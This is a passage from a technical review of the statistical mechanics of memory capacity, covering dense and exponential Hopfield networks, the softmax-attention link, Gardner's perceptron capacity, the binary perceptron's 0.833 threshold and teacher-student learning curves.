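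For n = 3 this equation has a solution with positive m up to α₃ = 0.084, or 840 patterns for 100 neurons. At that load about 8% of the bits are wrong. At half that load only 0.3% are wrong, but the network must start with an overlap above 0.475, so at most 26% of the cue's bits can be wrong. A poor cue fails because the signal m^(n−1) falls faster than m.

Noise in the neurons makes this worse. Rooke, Krotov and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory*, studied networks storing far fewer patterns than their capacity. At zero temperature, such a network recovers a pattern even from a poor cue. But at any positive temperature, when n > 2, the state m = 0 is a local minimum of the free energy, because near zero the entropy changes as m² and the energy only as mⁿ. According to their equations, recall at T = 1 requires a starting overlap of about 0.35 for n = 3 and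 0.67 for n = 6. They also found that, for a representative family of driving methods, higher-order networks need more power to work at the same speed.

### Biased patterns

The scaling N^(n−1) also relies on patterns with equally many +1s and −1s. In *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, Sakurai, Shimokawa and colleagues (2026) set each bit to 1 with probability q < ½ and to 0 otherwise, then subtracted the mean, so the rare value is 1 − q and the frequent value is −q. For n = 3, the error-free capacity keeps its order of N²/ln N. For even n ≥ 4, it drops from order N^(n−1)/ln N to order N^(n/2), and for odd n ≥ 5, it drops to order N^((n+1)/2).

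The case n = 4 shows the cause. The rare value is larger in magnitude than the frequent one, so switching a neuron from −q to 1 − q tends to increase the squared overlaps with all the other patterns, which lowers the energy. With p patterns this effect is of order pN and the signal is of order N³, so the neurons with the frequent value become unstable once p reaches order N². Adding a term to the energy that cancels the average effect restores the original scaling, at least in the Gaussian approximation that Sakurai and colleagues use.

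*Dense Associative Memory with biased patterns* (2026) uses a replica-symmetric calculation to reach a more favourable conclusion, that retrieval remains robust in networks where a fraction of the bits may be wrong. However, it too adjusts the learning rule and the dynamics to the bias.

### Exponential energies

Demircigil and colleagues went further and replaced the power with an exponential:

E = −Σ_μ e^(N m_μ).

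With N = 100, the recalled pattern contributes e¹⁰⁰ to the sum, and a pattern with an overlap of 0.1 contributes e¹⁰. The number of patterns p can now grow exponentially with N, and from here on α stands for (ln p)/N.

Demircigil and colleagues proved that all patterns are stable with high probability if α < (ln 2)/2, or fewer than 2^(N/2) patterns. A larger number could not work, because two of the random patterns would probably be identical or differ in a single bit. If the network must also repair random errors in one update of each neuron, the proven range extends only to α = 0.184 for cues with 10% wrong bits and to 0.065 for cues with 25%. For N = 100, these limits correspond to 10¹⁵ patterns for cues without errors, 10⁸ for cues with 10% wrong bits and about 700 for cues with 25%.

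A typical pattern remains stable at higher loads than the least stable one. Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Yet another exponential Hopfield model*, applied the signal-to-noise argument to one neuron in one pattern and obtained a limit of about 1.96^N patterns, or α = 0.675. In their simulation, a network of 22 neurons stored about 140,000 patterns almost perfectly.

### Crosstalk as a random energy model

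The Gaussian estimate of crosstalk assumes that many patterns contribute comparable amounts. With an exponential energy, a few patterns with unusually large overlaps can outweigh all the others. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (Lucibello and Mézard, 2023) accounts for this using the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida solved in 1981. This model has e^(αN) states whose energies are independent random numbers.

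Their network has real-valued neurons x instead of spins, and its energy is

E(x) = −(1/λ) ln Σ_μ e^(λ x·ξ^μ) + |x|²/2,

where x·ξ^μ is the inner product and λ sets how sharply the network favours the best-matching pattern. Suppose that the entries of the patterns are Gaussian with variance 1, and that the network is in pattern 1. The signal is e^(λN), because x·ξ¹ is close to N. The crosstalk is the sum of e^(λNε_μ) over all other patterns, where ε_μ = x·ξ^μ/N is a Gaussian number with variance 1/N. This sum is the partition function of a random energy model, with −ε_μ as the energies (per neuron) and λ as the inverse temperature.

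To evaluate the sum, count how many patterns have an overlap near ε. On average there are e^(N(α − ε²/2)). If ε exceeds √(2α), the exponent is negative and there are almost surely none. The patterns near ε together contribute

e^(N(α − ε²/2 + λε)),

which has its maximum at ε = λ. There are two cases:

- If λ < √(2α), patterns with overlap λ exist, and exponentially many of them share the sum. It is e^(N(α + λ²/2)).
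- If λ ≥ √(2α), no pattern has so large an overlap. The few patterns with overlaps near √(2α) dominate, and the sum is e^(λN√(2α)). Physicists call this condensation.

The network retrieves the pattern if the crosstalk is smaller than the signal e^(λN). For λ ≥ 1, the limit on α falls in the condensed case, where √(2α) = 1 gives α = ½. For λ < 1, it falls in the uncondensed case and is α = λ(1 − λ/2), which is 0.375 at λ = ½. The limit is sharp because the signal and the crosstalk are both exponential in N. With α = 0.3, λ = 1 and N = 100, the signal is already several billion times the crosstalk.

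These values of α are thresholds for a typical pattern. Retrieving all e^(αN) patterns is harder because even rare failures must be ruled out. Lucibello and Mézard multiplied the probability that one pattern fails by the number of patterns and required the result to vanish. For Gaussian patterns with λ above about 0.7, this guarantees retrieval of all patterns up to α = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is close to this bound. In the calculation, the most likely failures are patterns about 0.7 times the usual length that also have an unusually close neighbour.

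If all patterns have the same length, there are no such short patterns and the two thresholds coincide. The common threshold is α = 0.62 at λ = 1 and grows without limit as λ increases, roughly as ½ ln λ.

A high capacity is of little use if the cue must be almost perfect. For patterns of equal length and large λ, a typical pattern attracts a random starting state of the same length if the angle between them is smaller than θ, where

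cos θ = √(1 − e^(−2α)).

The angle is 65° at α = 0.1 and 37° at α = 0.5. With a million patterns and 1,000 neurons, far below capacity, it is about 80°, so even a faint resemblance is enough to retrieve a pattern. The calculation shows only that one update retrieves the pattern from within this angle, and Lucibello and Mézard conjecture that the basin extends no farther. Their derivation is not fully rigorous, and the exponential number of patterns limited the simulations to small N.

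### The softmax step of attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced the energy that Lucibello and Mézard analysed, and showed that its update rule is the attention step of a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. The gradient of E(x) is

x − Σ_μ a_μ ξ^μ, with a_μ = e^(λ x·ξ^μ) / Σ_ν e^(λ x·ξ^ν).

A gradient step of size one subtracts this from x and leaves

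x_new = Σ_μ a_μ ξ^μ.

The new state is an average of the patterns, weighted by the softmax of their inner products with the old state. Attention averages a set of value vectors, weighted by the softmax of the inner products between a query vector and a set of key vectors. The two operations are the same if x is the query, the patterns are both keys and values, and λ = 1/√N, the usual scaling in transformers. In general, a transformer computes the values with a separate matrix, which is equivalent to one more matrix multiplication after the update.

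The identity concerns one step of arithmetic and does not show that a trained transformer works as a memory for single patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues examined trained transformers and found that attention heads in the first layers mostly average over all patterns, while heads in higher layers mostly average over subsets of them. The patterns are vectors computed from the current input, so the capacity formula does not apply to the facts that a language model holds in its weights. A transformer layer also applies the step only once, and its output need not be close to any of the keys.

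The scaling λ = 1/√N also changes the capacity. Lucibello and Mézard show that the number of retrievable patterns then grows as e^(√N) instead of e^(αN). For vectors with 64 entries of variance 1, this is about 3,000 patterns.

### Capacity per stored parameter

Dense networks store more patterns per neuron than the n = 2 network, but almost all of the additional capacity comes from additional couplings. Multiplying out the powers in the energy gives about N²/2 different couplings for n = 2 and about N³/6 for n = 3. At their limits, the two networks store 0.138N and 0.084N² patterns of N bits each. After subtracting the information lost to wrong bits, this is about 0.24 bits per coupling for n = 2 and 0.30 for n = 3.

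The exponential network stores every pattern explicitly. Storing K memories of N independent bits generally takes on the order of KN parameters, according to *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023), which proposes that brain cells called astrocytes could help implement dense memories. A network of 100 neurons with 10⁸ patterns has to hold 10¹⁰ bits and compare its state with all the patterns at every update. A plain list of the patterns, searched for the closest match, would take the same storage.

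### Hidden neurons and several layers

*Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) points out that couplings between three or more neurons would be difficult to implement in a brain. The alternative is to add hidden neurons that connect to the visible ones through pairwise synapses. In the original version, only one hidden neuron is active at the end of recall, and it represents one whole memory, so the number of memories cannot exceed the number of hidden neurons.

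*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) removed this limit by letting each hidden neuron switch on independently when its input exceeds a threshold. If the visible neurons greatly outnumber the N_h hidden ones, the inputs to different hidden neurons hardly interfere, and all 2^(N_h) combinations of hidden states are stable. After training on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, a network with 784 visible and 50 hidden neurons had 57,913 distinct stable states for those images.

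Each of these states is a sum of some of the 50 basic images in the weights, so choosing the basic images determines all the states. The network has about 39,000 weights for 47 million pixels, so it can return recognizable versions of the digits but not exact copies. It exploits similarities among the images that independent random patterns lack.

*Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2026) uses several layers to link a cue to a target of another kind. Each of the L layers has N neurons and its own set of patterns, and the energy is lowest when all layers recall patterns with the same index. The number of stored associations grows as e^(ρN), where ρ grows roughly as L ln 2. Since the network has LN neurons, the exponent is about ln 2 per neuron, the same as the upper limit for a single layer of binary neurons. Adding layers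 also makes the network less tolerant of errors in the cue.

Agliari and colleagues tested the network on immune receptors and the molecular fragments they recognize, and on sentences labelled with the speaker's intent. It recalled the stored receptor pairs almost without error. On new cues it did better than chance but much worse than on stored ones, scoring 0.58 for sentences and 0.11 for receptors. The difference depended on how they encoded the data as spins.

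## Storing random labels in a perceptron

The Hebb rule and the dense networks are particular ways of storing patterns. Gardner asked how much a network could store with the best possible weights. The simplest case is a single neuron, the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It multiplies each of the N components of an input ξ by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum w·ξ.

Suppose a coin toss assigns the label +1 or −1 to each of p random inputs. Unlike labels from a teacher network, these labels follow no rule, so the perceptron can only memorize them. From here on, α is p/N, the number of examples per weight. The perceptron's capacity is the largest α at which some choice of weights reproduces every label.

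### Cover's count

Thomas Cover found the answer in 1965 by counting labelings. There are 2^p ways to label p points. Let C(p, N) be the number of labelings that a perceptron with N weights can produce, assuming that any N of the points are linearly independent.

Now add one more point. Every labeling that was possible before extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when the plane that separates the two labels can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. A plane that must pass through a given point has one dimension less to turn in, so this happens for C(p, N−1) labelings. Hence

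C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

A single point can have either label, so C(1, N) = 2, and the recursion gives

C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N−1.

For 4 points in 2 dimensions, this is 2(1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labelings. As the weight vector turns through a full circle, a label changes whenever the vector becomes perpendicular to one of the points, which happens twice per point. These 8 changes divide the circle into 8 arcs, each with its own labeling.

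Divided by 2^p, Cover's formula is the probability of at most N−1 heads in p−1 tosses of a fair coin. If p = 2N, there are 2N−1 tosses, and at most N−1 heads means fewer heads than tails. Exactly half of all labelings are therefore separable when there are twice as many points as weights. With 10 weights the change is gradual, from 69% of labelings at 18 points to 33% at 22. With 1,000 weights, only about one labeling in a million is not separable at 1,800 points, and about one in 100,000 is separable at 2,200. In the large-size limit the capacity is α = 2.

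### The volume of solutions

Gardner's calculation gives the same capacity, but it also covers stricter requirements and other kinds of weights. Rescaling the weights does not change the outputs, so we can set |w|² = N. The stability of an example with input ξ and label y is y w·ξ/√N, which for random weights is Gaussian with variance 1. Gardner required every stability to be at least κ, called the margin. At κ = 0 the labels only have to be correct, and a positive κ ensures that they stay correct when the input changes slightly.

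The Gardner volume V is the fraction of all weight vectors of the given length that meet these conditions. For κ = 0, a random weight vector gets each label right with probability ½, so the average of V is 2^(−p). This average is positive at every load and cannot reveal the capacity, so one must average ln V with the replica method. Lucibello and Malatesta work through the steps for weights of ±1 in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), and the calculation for weights of fixed length differs in one term. Averaging over the examples leaves only the overlap between pairs of solutions, q = w·w′/N. If replica symmetry holds,

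(ln V)/N = ½ ln(1−q) + q/[2(1−q)] + α × average over z of ln Q(u),

with u = (κ − √q z)/√(1−q).

The first two terms count the weight vectors that typically have overlap q with one another. In the third term, √q z is the part of an example's stability that all solutions share. The rest has variance 1−q and differs between solutions. Q(u) is the probability that the stability exceeds κ.

The overlap takes the value at which the expression is stationary:

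q = α(1−q) × average over z of g(u)², where g(u) = e^(−u²/2)/[√(2π) Q(u)].

For κ = 0, q = 0.5 at α = 0.84 and q = 0.8 at α = 1.45, so the angle between two random solutions falls from 60° to 37°. With more examples, the set of solutions shrinks towards a point, and q reaches 1 at capacity.

The capacity follows from this limit. As q approaches 1, u goes to plus infinity if z < κ and to minus infinity if z > κ. Since g(u) is close to u for large positive u and close to zero for large negative u, (1−q)g(u)² approaches (κ−z)² for z < κ and zero otherwise. A Gaussian z has the same distribution as −z, so the capacity is

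α_c(κ) = 1 / E[((z+κ)₊)²],

where E is the average over z and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For κ = 0 the average is ½ and the capacity is 2, as in Cover's count. For other margins, Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, gives the average in closed form as (κ²+1)(1−Q(κ)) + κe^(−κ²/2)/√(2π). At κ = 1 it is 1.92, so the capacity is about 0.52. It is 0.96 at κ = 0.5 and 0.20 at κ = 2.

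Replica symmetry holds here because the conditions are convex for κ ≥ 0. If two weight vectors satisfy them, so does every vector between them once rescaled to the right length, and the solutions cannot split into separate clusters. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula in 2003. A shorter proof by Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, also shows where the average in the formula comes from. Stojnic assigns a non-negative weight λ_μ to each example, with the squares of all λ_μ adding up to 1. No solution exists if, for every choice of w, some choice of λ makes

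Σ_μ λ_μ (κ − stability of example μ)

positive. A comparison theorem for Gaussian variables allows one to replace the random stabilities with two independent Gaussian vectors, one multiplying λ and one multiplying w. The best λ then contributes √(p E[((z+κ)₊)²]) and the best w contributes −√N. Their sum is positive exactly when α exceeds α_c(κ). Convexity supplies the argument in the other direction.

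### The best couplings for a recurrent network

The perceptron result also limits how many patterns a Hopfield network can store. A pattern is a fixed point of a recurrent network if every neuron's field has the same sign as its value in the pattern. For neuron i, the inputs are the values of the other N−1 neurons and the label is its own value ξᵢ^μ. As Stojnic describes, the conditions for different neurons involve different rows of the coupling matrix, so the network consists of N separate perceptrons with p examples each. If the patterns are random, no couplings can therefore make more than about 2N of them fixed points. This bound also applies to symmetric couplings (J_ij = J_ji), which are a special case.

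The Hebb rule stores only 0.138N patterns, even with a few wrong bits allowed. Dividing each neuron's field by the length of its row of couplings gives its stability in Gardner's units. At α = 0.138, the Hebb rule's stabilities in a stored pattern have mean 2.69 and standard deviation 1, so a few are negative. At the same load, Gardner's formula allows couplings that give every neuron a stability of at least 2.5, which is close to the Hebb rule's average.

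At 2N patterns the margin is zero, and damage to a few bits can flip neurons whose fields barely have the right sign, so a useful memory needs some margin. With κ = 1, changing 1% of the inputs at random adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to a neuron's stability. Even a neuron exactly at the margin then takes the wrong value about once in two million trials. With this margin, the network can store up to 0.52N patterns, still almost four times the capacity of the Hebb rule.

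### Weights of +1 or −1

If every weight must be +1 or −1, there are 2^N possible weight vectors, so one counts solutions instead of measuring a volume. This model is called the binary or Ising perceptron. The entropy is the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, divided by N. It is ln 2 at α = 0 and falls as examples are added.

With binary weights, the third term of Gardner's formula stays the same, but the terms that count weight vectors change. Taking the capacity to be the load at which q reaches 1, as before, now gives 4/π, or about 1.27. Lucibello and Malatesta point out that this cannot be right, because N binary weights hold only N bits and the labels would contain 1.27N. The predicted entropy at 4/π is also minus infinity.

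In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard concluded that the capacity for binary weights lies where the entropy reaches zero, at α = 0.833. With real-valued weights, the solutions draw close together near capacity, but with binary weights q is only 0.564 at capacity, so two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights. In the random energy model, too, the entropy reaches zero while the few remaining states are still far apart.

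Each random label carries one bit, so a perceptron stores at most 2 bits per real-valued weight and 0.833 bits per binary weight. Researchers have since measured how many bits language models store per parameter.

### Proving 0.833

The average number of solutions is 2^(N−p), which shows that the capacity is at most 1. This average is misleading when p/N is just below 1. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, it is about 10³⁰, yet almost every data set has no solution. Huang (2024), in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, traces the discrepancy to the centre of the set of solutions, which is the average of all solution vectors and depends on the data. Exponentially rare data sets with an unusual centre dominate the average number of solutions. In the late 1990s, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and separately Talagrand, proved only that the capacity lies between ε and 1 − ε for some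 ε > 0.

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity Lower Bound for the Ising Perceptron*, obtained the lower bound. They started from the inequality

probability that Z > 0 ≥ (average of Z)² / (average of Z²),

where Z is the number of solutions. Applied directly, the inequality is useless because the fluctuating centre makes the right-hand side exponentially small. Ding and Sun therefore estimated the centre first, using an iterative algorithm called approximate message passing. Given the estimate, they counted only the solutions that have prescribed overlaps with it. For these solutions the right-hand side stays bounded away from zero below 0.833, provided that an explicit function of one variable is negative except at two points. This gave solutions with positive probability, and later theorems by Changji Xu, and by Nakajima and Sun, raised that probability to nearly 1.

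An upper bound has to rule out all solutions, not just a convenient subset. Huang reversed the usual order by choosing the centre first and then drawing random examples consistent with it. The examples remain Gaussian, which makes the average number of solutions easy to compute. Huang showed that an event with exponentially small probability in this reordered model is also improbable in the original one. Above 0.833, the average vanishes if an explicit function of two variables is nowhere positive.

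Lucibello and Malatesta date the proof to 2024, but both conditions then rested on ordinary numerical computation, which cannot exclude rounding errors. In July 2026, Shmalo's *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* verified both with interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds on each computed number. Huang's condition was harder to verify because it concerns a function on an infinite plane, and the function equals zero at its maximum, where no bound of finite width can establish its sign. Shmalo changed coordinates to map the plane to a bounded region. Near the maximum, the proof bounds Huang's function from above by another function that curves downwards along every ray from that point, so Huang's function cannot exceed zero there. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

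Two AI systems did most of this work in long unattended sessions. Anthropic's Fable 5 devised the main mathematical approach and wrote most of the code, and OpenAI's Codex audited and repaired the result. Their cross-checks caught two errors, including a wrong sign in a second derivative. Interval arithmetic could not have detected either error, because it guarantees that the arithmetic is correct but not that the formulas are.

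### Isolated solutions

Krauth and Mézard's calculation also implied that the solutions below capacity are frozen. Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima predicted more precisely in 2014 that a typical solution has no other solution within a distance of order N, so changing any small fraction of its weights violates at least one example.

A simpler version of the problem shows why. Suppose that one picks a weight vector first and then draws only examples that it classifies correctly. A second vector that differs in a fraction x of the weights forms an angle θ with the first, where cos θ = 1 − 2x, and misclassifies each example with probability θ/π. The expected number of solutions at this distance is, to leading order, e^(NA) with

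A = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x) + α ln(1 − θ/π).

For small x, the first two terms are about x ln(e/x) and the last is about −2α√x/π. At any load, the square-root term is larger in magnitude when x is small enough, which makes A negative. At α = ½, this happens for x below about 0.002, so with 10,000 weights the nearest other solution typically differs in at least about 20 weights.

This argument does not carry over directly to real data sets, where the number of solutions is typically far below its average. In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Gong and Li (2026) avoided this problem and proved isolation at every positive load and every margin: with high probability, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips, where c and δ are positive constants. The fraction of solutions with a close neighbour has the total number of solutions Z in its denominator.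 Gong and Li drew the number of examples from a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of examples that exclude different sets of weight vectors independent. An additional example can only remove solutions, so it makes a given neighbour less likely to survive and 1/Z larger. Because these effects are opposite, a standard correlation inequality separates the two factors, and the fluctuations of Z no longer matter. The AI model GPT-6 proposed this use of the inequality.

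Freezing persists even when some errors are allowed. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, used the replica method to study weight vectors drawn at a positive temperature, with the number of misclassified examples as the energy. Typical vectors remain isolated at every temperature, because an arbitrarily small change in a stability can add a whole error. If the cost instead grows gradually with the size of the violation, the isolation can disappear at positive temperature. It also disappears among exact solutions if the draw favors those with larger stabilities strongly enough. The claim that solutions are isolated therefore applies to solutions drawn uniformly, and an algorithm need not draw them that way.

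### Dense clusters and algorithms

Message-passing algorithms find solutions for binary weights at substantial loads, and Kim and Roche proved that an efficient algorithm works at small loads. Huang and Kabashima later expected the best algorithms to fail here because the solutions are frozen, a link researchers have made in several other problems with random constraints, such as colouring random graphs.

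In 2015 Carlo Baldassi and colleagues proposed an explanation in which algorithms end up in rare regions packed with solutions, which exist alongside the isolated ones. These regions hold a vanishing share of all solutions, so the standard replica calculation misses them. Finding them requires weighting each solution by the number of others nearby.

Part of this picture is now proved. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly showed that at small loads, some solutions form a cluster that is connected by single flips and stretches across almost the whole space. An efficient algorithm finds solutions inside it. Gong and Li's theorem implies that any such cluster contains at most a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions. By combining the theorem with an earlier result on stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change slightly, they also showed that for Gaussian inputs, every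 stable algorithm that succeeds with high probability returns one of the rare solutions that have another solution within δN flips.

However, a solution with one neighbour need not lie in a dense region. The theorem rules out typical solutions as the explanation, but it does not establish that density guides the algorithms. Abbe, Li and Sly's cluster is well connected, which is not the same as being dense, and their proof covers only small loads.

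Malatesta and colleagues estimated the load at which the dense regions break up by counting groups of m solutions in which every pair has the same overlap. Above a load of about 0.784, no such groups exist for a range of overlaps, so solutions can be very close together or far apart but not in between. This gap is an obstacle for stable algorithms because their outputs would have to pass through the missing distances if one gradually replaced the data. If the gap persists across the related data sets, these algorithms would fail to find solutions at loads between 0.784 and 0.833, although solutions exist.

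The value 0.784 is less certain than 0.833. Larger groups are harder to place, so the threshold should fall or stay constant as m grows, but the computed threshold eventually rises. Malatesta and colleagues attribute this to their assumption of replica symmetry and regard 0.784 as an upper bound on the load where the gap appears. In their simulations with 8,000 weights, the success rate of a message-passing algorithm dropped sharply as the load increased, and the drop moved to higher loads when they accepted more errors. This matches the trend of the calculated thresholds only qualitatively.

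The argument also leaves out algorithms that are not stable, such as Gaussian elimination, which efficiently solves systems of random equations modulo 2 even though their solutions are frozen too. Nobody knows a comparable method for the binary perceptron. It is also not known whether efficient algorithms fail at the same load at which the well-connected clusters disappear.

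## Learning curves of a perceptron with a teacher

A teacher perceptron with a fixed weight vector w* labels each random input ξ with the sign of w*·ξ. Because these labels follow a rule, unlike random labels, a student perceptron trained on them can classify new inputs. The student learns its own weight vector w from p = αN labelled examples, where N is the number of weights. A learning curve shows how the generalization error, the probability that the student and the teacher disagree on a new input, falls as α grows.

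For any training method, this error depends only on the angle θ between w and w*, as Lucibello and Malatesta show with a drawing. Only the part of ξ that lies in the two-dimensional plane containing w and w* affects the two outputs. For Gaussian inputs, its direction is uniform over the full circle of 2π. The student and the teacher disagree in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, so the error is

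ε = 2θ/2π = arccos(R)/π,

where R = cos θ is the overlap between the student and the teacher. An overlap of 0 means guessing, and an overlap of 0.9 still means an error of 14%. In the replica calculation, the average over the inputs depends only on the mean and variance of their components. Independent components of +1 and −1 therefore give the same learning curves as Gaussian ones.

### Adding up the examples

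The simplest student uses the Hebb rule and adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label:

w = Σ_μ y^μ ξ^μ.

Along the teacher's direction, every example contributes a positive amount, the absolute value of a standard Gaussian number. Its average is √(2/π), so the component of w in this direction is p√(2/π). In each of the other N − 1 directions the contributions have random signs, and their sum has variance p. The squared length of w is therefore 2p²/π + pN, and dividing the component along the teacher by the length gives

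R = √(2α/(2α + π)).

The error is 0.29 at α = 1, 0.12 at α = 10 and 0.04 at α = 100. For large α it falls as 1/√(2πα), or 0.40/√α, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

This slow decline comes from the usual averaging of random noise. The Hebb student gives every example the same weight, whether or not it already classifies that example correctly. At α = 10 it still misclassifies about 8% of its training examples.

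### Students without training errors

Suppose instead that the student is a random choice among all weight vectors that classify every training example correctly. A simple count shows why its error falls faster. The share of weight vectors at angle θ from the teacher is proportional to (sin θ)^N, to leading order, and each of them gets one random example right with probability 1 − θ/π. The average volume of error-free students at this angle is thus proportional to

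exp N[ln sin θ + α ln(1 − θ/π)].

For large α, the exponent has its maximum at θ = π/α, which corresponds to an error of 1/α. The 1/α decay is correct, but the constant is too large because rare data sets dominate the average volume.

The replica method gives the correct constant, and one property of the problem simplifies the result. If the student knows how the teacher's weights were drawn, nothing in the data distinguishes the teacher from any other error-free weight vector. Two random solutions therefore have the same overlap with each other as each has with the teacher, so q = R. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition. It leaves one equation for R,

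R/√(1−R) = (α/π) G(R), where G(R) = average over z of e^(−Rz²/2)/Q(√R z),

with z a standard Gaussian variable and Q its tail probability, as before. The function G changes little, from 2 at R = 0 to 2.26 at R = 1. When α is large, √(1−R) is close to π/(2.26α). Since θ is then about √(2(1−R)), the error is √2/(2.26α), or 0.62/α.

The Bayes-optimal student takes a majority vote among all solutions, which in a large network is equivalent to using the average of all solution vectors as the student. Two solutions have overlap R, so the squared length of the average is R times that of a single solution, and its inner product with the teacher is RN. The overlap of the average with the teacher is therefore R/√R = √R. At small angles, replacing R by √R reduces the angle by a factor of √2, which lowers the error to 0.44/α.

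A third way to choose among the error-free students is to take the one with the largest margin, as a support vector machine does. Its error falls as 0.50/α, according to Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, who also give 0.625 and 0.442 as the constants for the random and the Bayes-optimal student. Solving the equations at particular loads gives these errors:

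| Examples per weight | Hebb | Random error-free | Maximum margin | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 34% | 27% | 25% |
| 10 | 12% | 6.2% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0.62% | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| Large α | 0.40/√α | 0.62/α | 0.50/α | 0.44/α |

With one example per weight, the Hebb student generalizes better than the random error-free student, although it gets about 7% of its training examples wrong. For very small α, its overlap with the teacher is √(2α/π), the Bayes-optimal value. Fitting all the data becomes an advantage only when there are enough examples to rule out most wrong directions.

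A single perceptron can reach the Bayes-optimal error without voting. Buhot and colleagues derived a cost function for which gradient descent finds the right weights. The cost of an example is infinite on the wrong side of the student's dividing plane, grows logarithmically as the example approaches the plane from the right side, and becomes negligible beyond a distance of a few times T, where T = tan θ for the optimal student. Since T shrinks as 1/α, the student learns mainly from examples close to the plane, while the Hebb rule weights all examples equally. In their simulations, small networks had slightly lower errors than the theory for infinite N predicts, and the difference vanished as N grew.

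The cost function is inconvenient because it has to change with α. Ordinary logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty on large weights performs essentially as well on this task, according to *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models* (Zdeborová, 2021).

### Comparison with worst-case bounds

Cover's count also leads to a worst-case bound on the generalization error. A classic argument of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis shows that a student that makes no errors on the training examples is unlikely to have a generalization error much above 4h(1/2α), where h(x) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability x. At α = 100 the bound is 18%, about thirty times the generalization error of a student chosen at random from those that fit all the examples. At α = 10 the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the error.

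For large α the bound falls as (ln α)/α, which differs from the true 1/α rate only by a logarithmic factor, so most of the difference between the bound and 0.62/α lies in the constant. Unlike 0.62/α, the bound also holds for the worst student that makes no errors on the training examples.

Zdeborová makes a similar comparison with a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model can fit random labels. A perceptron fits random labels perfectly up to α = 2, so the bound does not limit the error below this load, even though the Bayes-optimal student's error has already fallen to 25% at α = 1.

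### The error peak of the least-squares student

More examples can also make a student worse. This can happen to a student that treats the labels as numbers and minimizes the sum of (y − w·ξ)² over the training examples. If α is below 1, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the student picks the shortest one.

A linear function cannot reproduce the teacher's labels. With u = w*·ξ/√N, the best linear approximation of sign(u) is √(2/π) u, and the remainder has variance 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. The remainder acts as noise in the labels. A standard calculation with random matrices then gives

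R² = 2α(1−α)/(π − 2α) for α < 1,

R² = 2(α−1)/(2α + π − 4) for α > 1.

The error falls to 33% at α = 0.62, then rises to 50% at α = 1, where the student does no better than guessing. It falls back to 33% by α = 1.19 and reaches 21% at α = 2.

At α = 1 there are as many equations as unknown weights. The equations are nearly inconsistent in some directions, so the student can satisfy them only with very large weights that fit the noise. Just above α = 1, the part of the weight vector that fits the noise has squared length 0.36/(α−1), while the part along the teacher stays fixed. Below α = 1, the surplus weights allow shorter solutions. A penalty on large weights suppresses the peak. If the teacher's output were exactly linear, there would be no noise to fit and therefore no peak.

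Physicists found the peak around 1990. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named such curves "double descent", and researchers have since measured them in deep networks.

Far beyond the peak, the error of the least-squares student falls as 0.24/√α. This error is smaller than the Hebb rule's, but 1/√α is still the slower of the two rates, because the student keeps adjusting to examples that lie far from the dividing plane and are already classified correctly.

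### Sudden learning with weights of +1 or −1

When the weights can vary continuously, the student approaches the teacher gradually. If both have weights of +1 or −1, the student's error instead drops abruptly to zero at a finite load. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) found this drop by calculation and simulation in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*.

The count that explained isolated solutions also explains this jump, because it started from a weight vector chosen before the examples, as the teacher is here. The expected number of error-free students at a given distance from the teacher is again about e^(NA), where A is the sum of an entropy term and a data term. The entropy term is larger far from the teacher, where there are more students, and the data term is larger close to it. As before, the data term dominates at small distances, so there are no other error-free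 students close to the teacher. On the sphere, there are always weight vectors slightly closer to the teacher, and the typical student can move towards it in small steps. On the cube, A is zero at the teacher itself, negative next to it and, at low loads, positive again far away. As α grows, the distant maximum of A decreases, and once it falls below zero, the teacher is the only error-free student left.

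In this simple count, the maximum reaches zero at α = 1.448, where the competitors have an overlap of about 0.69 with the teacher. Because the count uses the average number of solutions, it proves that the teacher is the only solution above 1.448, but the true threshold can be lower. The replica calculation gives 1.245, a value Zdeborová credits to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida, who worked on the problem in 1989. At this threshold, the error on new examples drops from about 26% to zero for a random student that fits all the training examples, and from about 19% to zero for the majority vote.

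Identifying the teacher takes at least N examples, because its weights contain N bits of information and each label supplies at most one. The threshold of 1.245N examples is therefore close to the minimum. If the student does not use the fact that the teacher's weights are ±1, its error falls gradually, as in the table.

### The hard phase

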